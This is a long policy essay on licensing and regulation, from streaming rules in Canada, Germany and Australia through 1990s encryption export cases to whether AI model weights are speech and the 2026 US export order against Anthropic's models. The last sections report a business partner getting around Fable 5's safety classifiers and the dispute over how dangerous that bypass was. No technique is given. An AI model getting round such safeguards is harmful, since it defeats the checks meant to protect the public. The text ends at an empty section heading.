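The difference appears when the company and the regulator disagree. The FCC could put pressure on ABC just by reviewing its stations' licenses early, but the CRTC cannot pressure Netflix or Spotify this way. It can seek penalties, but a new service does not have to persuade the agency to let it operate, and an established one does not have to apply for renewal every few years. The CRTC therefore has less leverage over what the service shows and less power to make a reluctant company pay.

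### The payments stall

Amazon, Apple, Spotify and the Motion Picture Association-Canada challenged the 5 percent payments in the Federal Court of Appeal. They disputed the scope of the CRTC's authority, its treatment of foreign companies, and whether it could direct their money to purposes such as local news, according to the law firm Fasken's *Canadian broadcasting regulation in 2025 and implications for the year ahead* (2026). The court suspended the payments in December 2024 and heard the case in June 2025.

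Canada's constitution also gives the provinces powers of their own, and Michael Ryan asks in the Canadian Bar Review whether Parliament had authority to pass the Online Streaming Act. The federal claim appears to rest on the idea that streaming services are broadcasting, which would place them under federal control. If a court decided that streaming is not broadcasting, its ruling could undo more than the payments.

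The government intervened before the lawsuits were resolved. On June 3, 2026, less than two weeks after the CRTC raised the requirement to 15 percent, it announced that it would tell the agency to back down and would give the industry $600 million itself. *Ottawa tells CRTC to change course on increasing streamers' financial contributions* (Karadeglija, 2026) reported that the American ambassador and the US Motion Picture Association had both pressed for a change. Canada was trying to renew its trade agreement with the United States at the time. Asked whether this was a concession, Prime Minister Mark Carney said the government was looking at what the policy would cost Canadians.

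At first, it was unclear whether the original 5 percent contribution would survive. On July 17 a government lawyer, Michael Morris (2026), told the court that the government intended "to eliminate the base contribution requirement on streaming services" and replace the money with public funds. Eliminating the requirement could leave the judges with nothing to decide. An accounting firm that administers the payments told the funds to expect no new transfers by the August 31 deadline (Legree, 2026, *Streamers refuse to make scheduled ‘Cancon’ payments under Online Streaming Act*).

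Trade talks with the United States then broke down, partly over other rules that would require streaming services to ensure that Canadians can find Canadian programs. The CRTC said it would go ahead with those rules (Karadeglija, 2026, *CRTC to go ahead with implementing Cancon streaming rules U.S. opposes*). Legree (2026, *‘Nothing further to report’*) reported in September that the government still planned to eliminate the payments. This suggests that the government had reasons beyond the failed talks for eliminating them, though it may also have wanted to make new talks easier.

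To cancel the payments, the government has to issue a policy direction to the CRTC. Geist (2026) explains in *Starting Over* that the minister must consult the agency, present a draft to both houses of Parliament and allow at least 30 days for comments. He also doubts that a direction, which is meant to set broad policy, can be used to undo a specific decision.

Five months after the June announcement, the government had still not released a draft, but it had decided how to divide the $600 million. Geist (2026), in *Back-of-the-Napkin Cultural Policy*, found that it largely copied the CRTC's list of recipients. The Canada Media Fund, which finances television and other programs, will get $213.4 million, compared with the roughly $56 million that streaming services would have paid it. Culture minister Marc Miller insisted on November 9 that the services will eventually have to pay their fair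 share, but would not say when (Van Dyk, 2026, *Culture minister insists Canada will eventually force streaming giants to pay*).

| Duty of streaming services | Who it covers | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Register with the CRTC | Services earning more than $10 million a year in Canada | In force |
| Pay 5 percent of Canadian revenue into funds | Services with at least $25 million that have no ties to a Canadian broadcaster | Suspended by the court; the government intends to eliminate it |
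| Spend 15 percent on Canadian programs, including the 5 percent | Video services with at least $25 million that have no ties to a Canadian broadcaster | Announced by the CRTC; the government wants it revised |
| Make Canadian programs easy to find | The CRTC has still to work out the details | The CRTC is going ahead |

The government says it will not repeal the Act, so streaming services remain broadcasters under Canadian law. But their most expensive duty is on hold more than three years after Parliament reclassified them.

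### Germany: when a live stream needs a license

German regulators went further than Canada's and told some streamers they needed a broadcasting license. Germany's sixteen states are responsible for broadcasting and set common rules by treaty. The Federal Constitutional Court has long held that broadcasting needs special rules because of its wide reach, immediacy and power to influence people. The states therefore use licensing to help keep any one owner from dominating public opinion. This reasoning does not depend on a shortage of frequencies, so regulators could apply it to the internet.

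Under the treaty in force until November 2020, a video stream was broadcasting if it met four conditions:

- Everyone watched it at the same time, instead of starting it when they liked.
- It followed a schedule.
- Someone shaped it editorially, for example by selecting topics or adding commentary. A fixed camera pointed at a beach would normally fail this condition.
- At least 500 people could watch at once.

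The last condition concerned how many people could watch, so an ordinary public stream on Twitch or YouTube would meet it even if only ten people watched.

The best-known case involved PietSmiet, a group of German gamers who film themselves playing and talking. Their Twitch channel, PietSmietTV, showed their videos around the clock. In March 2017 the state media authorities' joint licensing commission decided that this was unlicensed broadcasting and gave the group until the end of April to apply for a license. The license fee could range from €1,000 to €10,000. PietSmiet took the channel offline instead.

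The group could keep offering its videos on YouTube without a license, because viewers there chose what to watch and when. The internet carried the videos in both cases, but the law required a license for the Twitch channel because it worked like television.

In 2018 the regulators turned to BILD, Germany's best-selling newspaper, which was streaming three shows on its website and social media. German newspapers need no license in print or online, but the regulators decided that these shows were broadcasting. BILD sued, and in September 2019 the Berlin Administrative Court ruled that the shows were broadcasting even though a newspaper produced them, because they were live, planned, editorial and open to the general public.

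The test treated similar programs alike regardless of technology, as its designers intended, but it also covered far more people than they had in mind. Before cheap streaming, hardly anybody could put on a scheduled live program for 500 people without a studio and either a transmitter or a place on a cable system, so a low threshold caught few amateurs. Once anyone with a webcam could do it, regulators had to either pursue thousands of hobbyists or choose whom to pursue. The media authorities themselves asked the states to replace licensing with notification for such streams. Internet radio stations had needed only to notify the authorities since 2009.

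### The viewer threshold of 2020

The states replaced the old treaty with the State Media Treaty, which took effect on November 7, 2020. Broadcasting still means a live, scheduled and editorial program for the general public. But a broadcaster no longer needs a license if its program averages fewer than 20,000 simultaneous users over six months, or if the program has only minor importance in forming public opinion. Broadcasters who want certainty can ask the media authority to confirm that they are exempt.

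The new threshold is forty times as high as the old one and counts actual viewers. This suits the purpose of the license better, because a stream with few viewers is unlikely to dominate public opinion, even if anyone could watch it. Small streamers must still follow rules on matters such as advertising and the protection of minors. As in Canada, a service can be a broadcaster with legal duties without needing a license.

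Nobody knows how many people will watch a program before it starts, so the treaty considers how large the audience is likely to become as well as the actual number of viewers. If a stream outgrows its exemption, its operator can apply for a license then, and the regulator can stop the stream if the operator does not apply.

### Australia leaves streaming out

Australia took the opposite course. Its broadcasting statute lets the communications minister declare that a type of service is not broadcasting, and in September 2000 the minister, Richard Alston, did so for television and radio programs delivered over the internet. The exclusion does not apply to services that use the broadcasting frequencies. Australia therefore explicitly made regulation depend on the delivery channel, and later governments renewed the exclusion.

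In November 2025 the Australian Parliament required streaming services with more than one million Australian subscribers to invest at least 10 percent of their expenditure for Australia, or 7.5 percent of their Australian revenue, in new Australian programs. It did so without classifying the services as broadcasters or requiring them to get a license.

### What replaced the channel

Each of the three countries replaced the delivery channel with several tests, using different ones to decide what counts as broadcasting, who needs a license and who has other duties.

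| | What counts as broadcasting | Who needs a license | What triggers the main duties for streaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Function: sending programs to the public, live or on demand | Stations and cable companies, unless exempt; no online service | Revenue of $10 million for registration and $25 million for payments |
| Germany | Function: live, scheduled, editorial programs | Programs that average at least 20,000 simultaneous users, unless they matter little to public opinion | Function, with a license added for large audiences |
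| Australia | Channel: internet services are excluded | Broadcasters, but no internet service | More than one million subscribers for investment in local programs |

Revenue and audience size are good triggers for regulating a service that a company keeps operating, because the regulator can wait to impose duties until the company grows. These triggers would work in much the same way for a company that sells access to an AI model through an API. They are less useful for downloadable weights, which a developer cannot recall once the number of users is known.

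## Encryption in the 1990s: the same code, licensed on disk and free in print

In the 1990s the US government tried to control encryption software, which nobody can recall once it has spread. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Officials feared that strong encryption would stop American intelligence agencies from reading the foreign communications they intercepted. The government therefore put the software on the same list as tanks and body armor, so exporters needed a license. But they could send a printed copy of the same code abroad without one.

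### A book and a diskette

In February 1994 the engineer Philip Karn asked the State Department whether *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier, needed an export license. Part of the book is source code for encryption programs. People write and read source code in a language such as C, and a program called a compiler must translate it into object code, a string of 0s and 1s, before a computer can run it.

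The State Department told Karn that the book needed no license. A week later he asked about a diskette containing the same source code, and the department classified it as a "defense article" that required a license. Karn pointed out that the rules exempted information in the public domain. The U.S. Department of State (1994) replied that this exemption covered only technical data, which did not include cryptographic software.

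Karn sued, and in *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey ruled against him. Richey assumed for the sake of argument that the First Amendment covered the code. Because officials wanted to keep foreign intelligence targets from using the code, regardless of the ideas it expressed, he applied a fairly lenient test from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on burning draft cards. Under this test, a form of intermediate scrutiny, the government must have an important purpose other than suppressing ideas and must not restrict much more speech than that purpose requires.

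Karn objected that foreigners could already get the code from the book or the internet. Richey answered that the president, not a court, should judge how much the spread of encryption harmed national security. He also found it reasonable to treat the book and the diskette differently, because a reader of the book would have to type or scan in the code. Karn had conceded that this took more time and effort than using the diskette.

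At the end of 1996 President Clinton moved the licensing of nonmilitary encryption to the Commerce Department, and Karn tried again. The U.S. Department of Commerce (1997) gave him the same answer, saying that it regulated encryption source code for its "functional capacity", not for any information the code might convey.

### PGP crosses the Atlantic on paper

The extra effort of using code from a book could justify the distinction between disk and print only if it deterred people, and it did not deter fans of PGP. PGP (Pretty Good Privacy) was an encryption program by the American programmer Philip Zimmermann. In 1995 MIT Press published its source code as a book. Michael Hortmann, a mathematician at the University of Bremen, wrote that year about reconstructing the program by scanning the pages (Hortmann, 1995, *new source of PGP sourcecode*). He noted that international booksellers seemed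 to ignore the warning in the foreword that the State Department had not cleared the book for export.

In 1997 Zimmermann's company published the source code of PGP 5.0 as 6,000 pages in 12 volumes. The Norwegian activist Ståle Schumacher and others bought the set and took it to Norway to scan, according to The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned*. Someone had already put an electronic copy on a Dutch server, presumably in breach of the export rules, but Schumacher wanted a version that was "perfectly legal". For a later release, the publisher printed visible marks for spaces and tabs, which made scanning errors easier to correct. Scanning still took one computer several days.

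The license requirement made some work for volunteers but did not stop the program from spreading. The Commerce Department saw this weakness and reserved the right to restrict printed code that was easy to scan.

Nobody could export a large AI model in print, because a trillion weights, at a thousand per page, would fill a billion pages. The practical question for weights is whether the government can require a license to post a file online. Two professors raised the same question about encryption code.

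### Is source code speech?

As a graduate student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, partly to make a political point. The export rules covered encryption but not hash functions, which reduce a text to a short fingerprint, and Bernstein showed that a programmer could easily turn a hash function into encryption. When he asked to publish, the State Department told him he needed a license for his source code, his instructions in English and his academic paper. It exempted the paper only after he sued.

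In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled two to one for Bernstein. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ*, Judge Betty Fletcher (1999) wrote that cryptographers use source code to explain their ideas to each other, much as economists use graphs. The government argued that code was different because it could control a computer. Fletcher replied that computers would soon obey spoken commands, and that this should not give officials the power to license speech.

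The court found that the code was expression, so it treated the license as a prior restraint, a rule that stops speech before publication. American courts presume that such rules are unconstitutional because they fear that officials will use a license to favor some speakers, and that others will censor themselves to avoid trouble.

A licensing scheme for speech can be constitutional if it has the safeguards the Supreme Court set out in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that approved films. Officials must decide within a short, fixed time, and a court must be able to review the decision promptly. Officials must also go to court to justify a refusal, though judges disagree about whether this applies to every scheme. Fletcher found that the encryption rules failed the first two requirements. The Commerce Department had 90 days to decide, but it could refer an application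 to the president, who had no deadline, and rejected applicants could not go to court. Officials also had almost unlimited discretion, because they could refuse a license whenever an export might conflict with national security or foreign policy.

Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He accepted that Bernstein used his code to communicate, but thought most people wanted encryption code only to protect their messages. He saw the exemption for books as evidence that the government was not trying to suppress ideas. This is a fair point about the government's motives, but the exemption also let Fletcher's side ask why a scientist should need permission to put the same ideas on a website.

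Fletcher stressed that her ruling was narrow. She did not hold that all software is speech, and she expressed no opinion on object code. On September 30, 1999, Chief Judge Procter Hug withdrew the opinion in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* because a majority of the court's judges had voted to rehear the case. They never decided it, because the government changed the rules first. Lawyers still quote the opinion, but it is not binding.

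The other professor, Peter Junger, taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University and wanted to put encryption code on his website. The Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook without a license but would need one for an electronic version if it contained the encryption software. In April 2000 another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, held that source code was protected speech (Chief Judge Boyce Martin, 2000, *Junger v. Daley*).

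Martin did not rule the license requirement unconstitutional. He wrote that because code also does things, a court should consider its function when weighing the government's reasons for a restriction. National security could outweigh the right to publish, but the government would have to show that the harm was real and that the rule would reduce it. This was more demanding than Richey's approach. Martin sent the case back to the lower court to consider the new rules.

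The surviving precedent is therefore narrower than the slogan "code is speech" suggests. *Junger* held that source code is protected but left open whether the government may license it. Only the withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion struck down the licensing requirement.

### From license to notification

The Commerce Department issued the new rules in January 2000. Anyone could export publicly available encryption source code without a license or prior review, as long as they sent the department a copy or the web address by the time they released it. They could not charge a royalty on products that others made with the code, or knowingly send it to certain embargoed countries. But merely posting it online did not break the embargo, even though people in those countries could download it.

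Karn's diskette and Junger's website no longer needed a license. Whether source code was printed or electronic now mattered much less than whether it was public. The change made more sense as an admission that the government could no longer control code already in circulation than as a way to keep encryption from foreign adversaries, since a public file reaches more of them than a private sale does. US export law has since made a similar exception for published model weights.

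### Can anyone read the weights?

*Junger* may not protect somebody who posts weights. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024) that it would not. A programmer can read source code and see the idea behind it, but even an expert learns almost nothing from a model's billions of numbers without running the model or analyzing it with other software. Rozenshtein compares weights to object code, on which the Ninth Circuit had declined to rule.

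Researchers learn from weights, just as they learn from source code, but this alone cannot make weights speech. Rozenshtein borrows an example from Orin Kerr, another law professor, who had criticized *Junger* for protecting code on the ground that it conveys ideas about itself. Letting someone take a padlock apart may be the best way to explain it, but nobody thinks that a padlock is speech.

In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, the lawyer Michel Paradis (2024) responds to the claim that speech must be readable in its raw form. He points out that people cannot read the pits on a compact disc and need a machine to turn them into music, yet the First Amendment protects the music. This is a good answer, but a disc player reproduces a song that somebody chose to record, while a model produces text that nobody wrote and that depends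 on what the user asks. Paradis concedes this difference but finds nothing in existing law that makes it decisive. Whether people can read the weights therefore matters less than whether anyone is expressing something through them.

### Do weights express anything?

Paradis thinks that developers express themselves when they select the text on which a model trains and decide how much importance to give each part. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained only on MSNBC transcripts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a social media case, the Supreme Court said that compiling and arranging other people's speech can itself be expression. Paradis concludes that rules on the size, development or release of language models should face strict scrutiny, which would require the government to have a compelling purpose and tailor the rule narrowly to it.

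Rozenshtein had argued the opposite with two other law professors, Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield, in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*. They were defending a California bill, later vetoed, that would have restricted the release of some dangerous models. They wrote that developers build language models to be able to produce almost any statement. ChatGPT may generate the claim that Paul was the best Beatle even if the user and everyone at OpenAI disagree. On this view, a model is a tool for making speech, and the First Amendment protects such tools less than speech itself.

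Which argument is stronger depends on the rule. A law banning models that criticize the government would target the choices Paradis describes, and Salib and his coauthors agree that a court should strike it down. But a developer whose model can help someone make a biological weapon is probably not expressing anything through that ability, and a rule against releasing such a model would target what it can do.

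Courts have upheld rules of this kind for ordinary software. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but still let a judge order a website to remove it. In *CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000), the same court had allowed the government to require the seller of a currency futures trading program to register, because he had told customers to follow its buy and sell signals without thinking about them. Today's AI agents run commands that people may never read, which makes them more like that program than like a newspaper.

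Paradis leaves room for some regulation. He distinguishes the weights, which he regards as data that represents speech, from the algorithms that use them to produce an answer. The government could regulate the algorithms more easily, because courts give less protection to instructions for doing something. Regulating the algorithms would not help much with dangerous models, because the same software can often run both harmless and dangerous models, which differ in their weights. Paradis also thinks the government could forbid AI systems to give instructions for making illegal drugs. In practice, only a host could enforce such a ban with filters.

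Strict scrutiny would not necessarily defeat a rule on weights. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups, even in peaceful ways of settling disputes. But the government would have trouble showing that a rule based on a compute threshold was narrowly tailored, because it would cover every model above a certain amount of training, including harmless ones. A rule that applied only to models that had shown a specific dangerous ability in tests would be easier to defend.

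### A license to publish and a license to host

Even if weights are speech, the government may be able to license their release. The strictest limits on prior restraints come from cases such as the Pentagon Papers (1971), in which the Supreme Court let newspapers publish a secret history of the Vietnam War. Two justices in the majority wrote that the government had not shown that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. Such damage is hard to prove for a model that no one has yet misused.

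In 1979 a federal judge blocked a magazine from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. An order against one open-weight model would become just as pointless if another developer released an equally capable one.

But the Supreme Court is more tolerant of permits that do not depend on what people want to say. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), it upheld a permit requirement for large gatherings in parks. Such a permit does not need every safeguard from *Freedman*, but it must have clear standards and allow effective review in court. A license to release weights might qualify for this treatment if it depended on measured abilities, such as how well a model can break into computer networks. It would be more vulnerable to challenge if officials could also consider the political slant of the model's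 output.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing regime. This is sensible because a regime with clear standards, deadlines and court review could survive a legal challenge either way. It would also protect developers from favoritism if courts decided that weights are not speech. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models, which makes these protections more important.

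However, if a deadline arrives before officials finish testing a model, they must either let the developer publish it or refuse without good evidence. A mistaken approval would be permanent. Congress could reduce this problem by requiring developers to submit models well before release, but not by giving officials unlimited time, as the encryption rules did.

Clear standards may be harder to achieve than deadlines. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a mayor refuse permits for newspaper racks when he thought they were not in the public interest. Courts have accepted almost the same words in broadcast licensing because spectrum is scarce, but an AI license could not rely on that exception. The Trump administration's framework for AI models is a more extreme case, because developers can hardly challenge a standard they have not seen. *The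 Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) noted in October that the administration had not published the framework, which left it unclear which models were covered.

A license to host a model raises a different speech question, because the company doesn't publish the weights and customers read only the model's answers. Barthold (2026) argues in *AI + 1A* that the First Amendment protects these answers because Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and because AI companies exercise editorial control when they choose training data and set guardrails. A hosted chatbot could therefore have a stronger claim to protection than a file of weights, even though it is easier to control.

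The government also has weaker reasons to act in advance on a hosted model, because it can still order the company to fix the model or shut it off later. A hosting license would give officials the kind of lasting influence over a company that the FCC has over ABC's stations.

This gives the government a better argument for licensing downloads than for licensing hosted services. Rozenshtein adds that people may have a right to use AI models, much as they have a right to play video games, but that most of them can do so through the cloud without having the weights. That is true for someone who wants help with an essay, but less true for a researcher who needs to examine the model or a hospital that cannot send its records to another company. In *Bernstein*, Fletcher rejected a similar argument about alternatives. She observed that Adam Smith wrote *The Wealth of Nations* without equations,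 but that this would not allow the government to review economics papers that contain them.

Her reply would help developers only if courts decided that weights are speech. If weights are not speech, cloud access is a reasonable alternative for most users, but only while the government allows it. In June 2026 the US government restricted cloud access too, by treating API access as an export.

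## US export controls: from closed weights in 2025 to API access in 2026

In January 2025, seventeen months before the US government restricted API access to two of Anthropic's models, the outgoing Biden administration issued export controls on model weights instead. The controls were part of the AI Diffusion Rule, issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports of civilian technology with military uses. Most of the rule concerned computer chips, but it also put the weights of the most powerful closed models on the export control list for the first time.

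### Weights, but not access

Under the rule, a company needed a license to send a closed model's weights abroad if it had used more than 10^26 operations to train the model, ten times the threshold in the European Union's AI Act. The rule exempted many transfers to close allies. For countries such as China, the Bureau would refuse licenses by default, as the law firm Miller & Chevalier explains in *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

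US officials wanted to keep closed model weights from foreign armies and intelligence agencies, which could run a copy on their own machines and remove its safeguards. They set the control's threshold high enough to exempt nearly every model then in use. The control also did not apply to closed models weaker than the best open-weight model, since foreigners could already download something better.

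The White House wrote in *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the rule did "not in any way inhibit" the publication of open weights. The Bureau judged that the economic and social benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being, partly because the best of them were less capable than the best closed models. By December 2026 the strongest Chinese model was only about three months behind. Under the exemption for open weights, a developer might need a license to send a large model to one hospital in Brazil, but not to publish its weights for anyone to download, including the Chinese army.

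The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* did not restrict API access, which does not give customers the weights. It did affect cloud companies that helped to make models. Its list of warning signs included certain foreign companies renting computing power to train a model above the threshold. Such a customer would probably want to transfer the finished weights to its home country.

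### A rule that nobody enforced

Two legal commentaries disagree about when the government rescinded this rule, and both give dates that are too early. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, writes that President Trump rescinded it as soon as he returned to office. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* dates the rescission to May 2025.

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Bureau announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to replace it. A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined that announcement in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026). GAO found that the rule was still legally in effect because the Commerce Department had not taken the steps needed to repeal it.

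The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the rule on November 19, 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), and acknowledged that it had never enforced the rule. The repeal also removed the entry for model weights from the control list, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The license requirement for closed weights had existed for 22 months and had never stopped a shipment. Published weights still need no license, because the export rules generally exclude technology and software that anyone may obtain and pass on.

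### Why using software remotely was not an export

US law treats some transfers within the country as exports, called "deemed exports". If an engineer in Texas shows controlled blueprints to a Brazilian colleague there, this counts as an export to Brazil. A deemed export requires the "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person, which generally means someone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident.

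For years, the Bureau held in advisory opinions, which are letters interpreting its rules, that letting foreigners use software on an American server was not an export of either kind. It issued three such opinions. In 2009 it wrote that renting out computing power is a service and does not export the computer. In 2011 it wrote that cloud companies did not need deemed-export licenses for foreign employees who maintained their systems. In 2014 it applied similar reasoning to software that customers use over the internet without downloading it. For example, an accountant in Paris can run an American program on a server in Virginia and receive the results without receiving a copy of the program.

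The law firm Mayer Brown notes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that companies relied on these opinions, which were still on the Bureau's website in June 2026. But the opinions left a gap in the chip controls. A Chinese company that could not legally buy the best American chips could rent time on them in another country.

The Remote Access Security Act would let the Bureau regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled technology. Rozenshtein explains that the House passed it in January 2026 because export controls had not traditionally covered such access. The vote suggests that many lawmakers thought the Bureau lacked this power, but it does not prove they were right, since one chamber's vote is not law and Congress sometimes spells out powers that an agency already has. The bill was still pending on June 30, 2026.

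In November the Bureau addressed the gap without relying on the bill. The rule that repealed the Diffusion Rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the exporter knows the center will supply Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Because the license covers shipping the chips, the Bureau did not have to claim that remote use is itself an export. The rule took effect immediately, but the Bureau published its criteria and is accepting comments until January 19, 2027.

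Five months earlier, the Commerce Department had claimed a much broader power over remote use, in a private letter to one company.

### Eighteen days in June

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order that invited developers to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it created no mandatory licensing, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026).

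Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests resembling hacking attempts. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of vetted organizations for defending computer systems. According to the Miami Herald, a person close to the company told reporters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

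At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He wrote that the company needed a license to export either model to any country or to any foreign person, "wherever located". Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. Bloomberg, which saw a copy of the letter, reported that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary (republished by News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026).

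The order concerned foreigners, but Americans lost access too. Blocking requests from abroad would not have been enough, because a German student in Boston was also a foreign person, as were some of Anthropic's employees. The company said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) adds that many people use a model through another company's product. Anthropic might recognize that company's account without knowing who had typed the request.

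Anthropic therefore shut off both models for everyone that evening, while its older models remained available. A chipmaker barred from selling to foreigners can usually keep selling at home, but a company that has never asked its hundreds of millions of users for their nationality cannot easily do the same. The UK's AI Security Institute, which had been testing the models, also lost access, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

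On June 26 Lutnick allowed a list of approved organizations to use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. He wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place against diversion, the risk that the technology would reach the wrong people (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). Fable 5 stayed offline, so the version with fewer safeguards returned first. This made some sense, because Anthropic and the government knew who would use Mythos 5.

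Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day.

### Two accounts of the bypass

Both sides agree that one of Anthropic's business partners had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and that the government learned of it. Anthropic later named the partner as Amazon, a major investor in the company and a supplier of its computing power. The two sides disagree about how dangerous the bypass was.

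David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the fullest public account of the government's position in statements that Rozenshtein summarizes. Sacks said a trusted partner had shown that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. In his account, the government used export controls reluctantly, as a last resort against a company that had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

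Officials have a good argument for acting quickly in such a case. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, only the safeguards kept the public from using hacking abilities that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous for general release. Someone who can get around those safeguards in a minor case may be able to do so in a serious one. If officials had waited for proof of a serious bypass, they might have learned of it only through an attack.

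Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and that the government had misunderstood it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it had received only verbal evidence, and that the bypass had revealed a few minor software flaws that other public models could find without one. It also argued that no developer can yet make safeguards that are impossible to get around, and that nobody could release a new model if one narrow failure were enough to recall it.

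After two weeks of review, Anthropic gave more detail in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. But every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic concluded that the technique had not unlocked any of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart.

If Anthropic's comparison is right, the shutdown did not prevent anyone from doing what Amazon's researchers had done. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Anthropic reported that the Commerce Department's own AI testing center had examined the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Even so, Anthropic found a weakness to fix and trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocks more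 harmless requests.

Neither of Anthropic's statements addresses Sacks's claim that the company had refused to fix the problem before the order. On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether the department had first requested a voluntary fix, and how long it had given the company (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). They also asked for the technical evaluations behind the order. Without those evaluations, outsiders can examine the government's reasons in much less detail than Anthropic's.

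### What the government relied on

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the Bureau inform a company that it needs a license for an item that might otherwise reach a foreign military intelligence agency. These notices, called "is informed" letters, take effect immediately, without public comment. The Bureau had already used them to restrict Nvidia's chip sales to China.

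The military intelligence regulation covers particular countries, including China and Russia, but Lutnick's order also covered Canadians and Britons. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the Bureau some factual basis for concern about foreign spies. However, the firm found no precedent for using this ground to require a license for every foreign person. The emerging technology provision is not limited to particular countries, but the House members asked whether the department had carried out the interagency review and given the public notice that the statute requires.

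Even if the department could control the models, it had to show that API access exports them. Lutnick's order treated this access as a release. The Harvard Law Review essay calls this "a considerable stretch", because a customer sees the model's answers but never its weights, architecture or source code. In 2016 the Bureau itself explained that briefly seeing an item does not necessarily release the technology behind it, and neither does a theoretical chance of access.

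The government could reply that customers can extract much of a model's ability from its answers. In distillation, a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the responses. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this. The Harvard essay responds with an analogy to object code, which the regulations expressly exclude from deemed exports even though an expert can sometimes work backward from it to the source code.

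The analogy works well for someone who asks Fable 5 to improve a cover letter. It is less convincing for a customer who sends millions of questions to copy the model, and who may reproduce much of what the developer built. But the government could require limits on suspicious accounts without shutting out everyone else.

Rozenshtein suggests instead that an answer that helps a foreign user build a cyberweapon might itself be controlled technology, because the regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use something. This theory avoids the question of release, since the user receives the answer. But it would justify restricting only dangerous answers, unless the model's filters were too weak to stop them, and the two sides dispute how weak the filters were. The theory also does not match Lutnick's letter, which required a license for the models themselves.

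The case for the order was stronger where it covered Anthropic employees who work with the weights. Rozenshtein considers weights the best fit for export control because they are the technology itself. But he warns that excluding foreign researchers could keep a company from fixing the problem that worries the government. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, report that up to 70 percent of the technical staff at leading US laboratories are foreign-born. The order would have excluded a smaller share, since many of them have become citizens or permanent residents.

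Chris McGuire, who worked on AI policy in the Biden administration, told Schneider (2026) in *Emergency Pod* that the administration had generally exempted controls on emerging technology from the deemed-export rule to avoid disrupting American businesses.

### A lawsuit without a ruling

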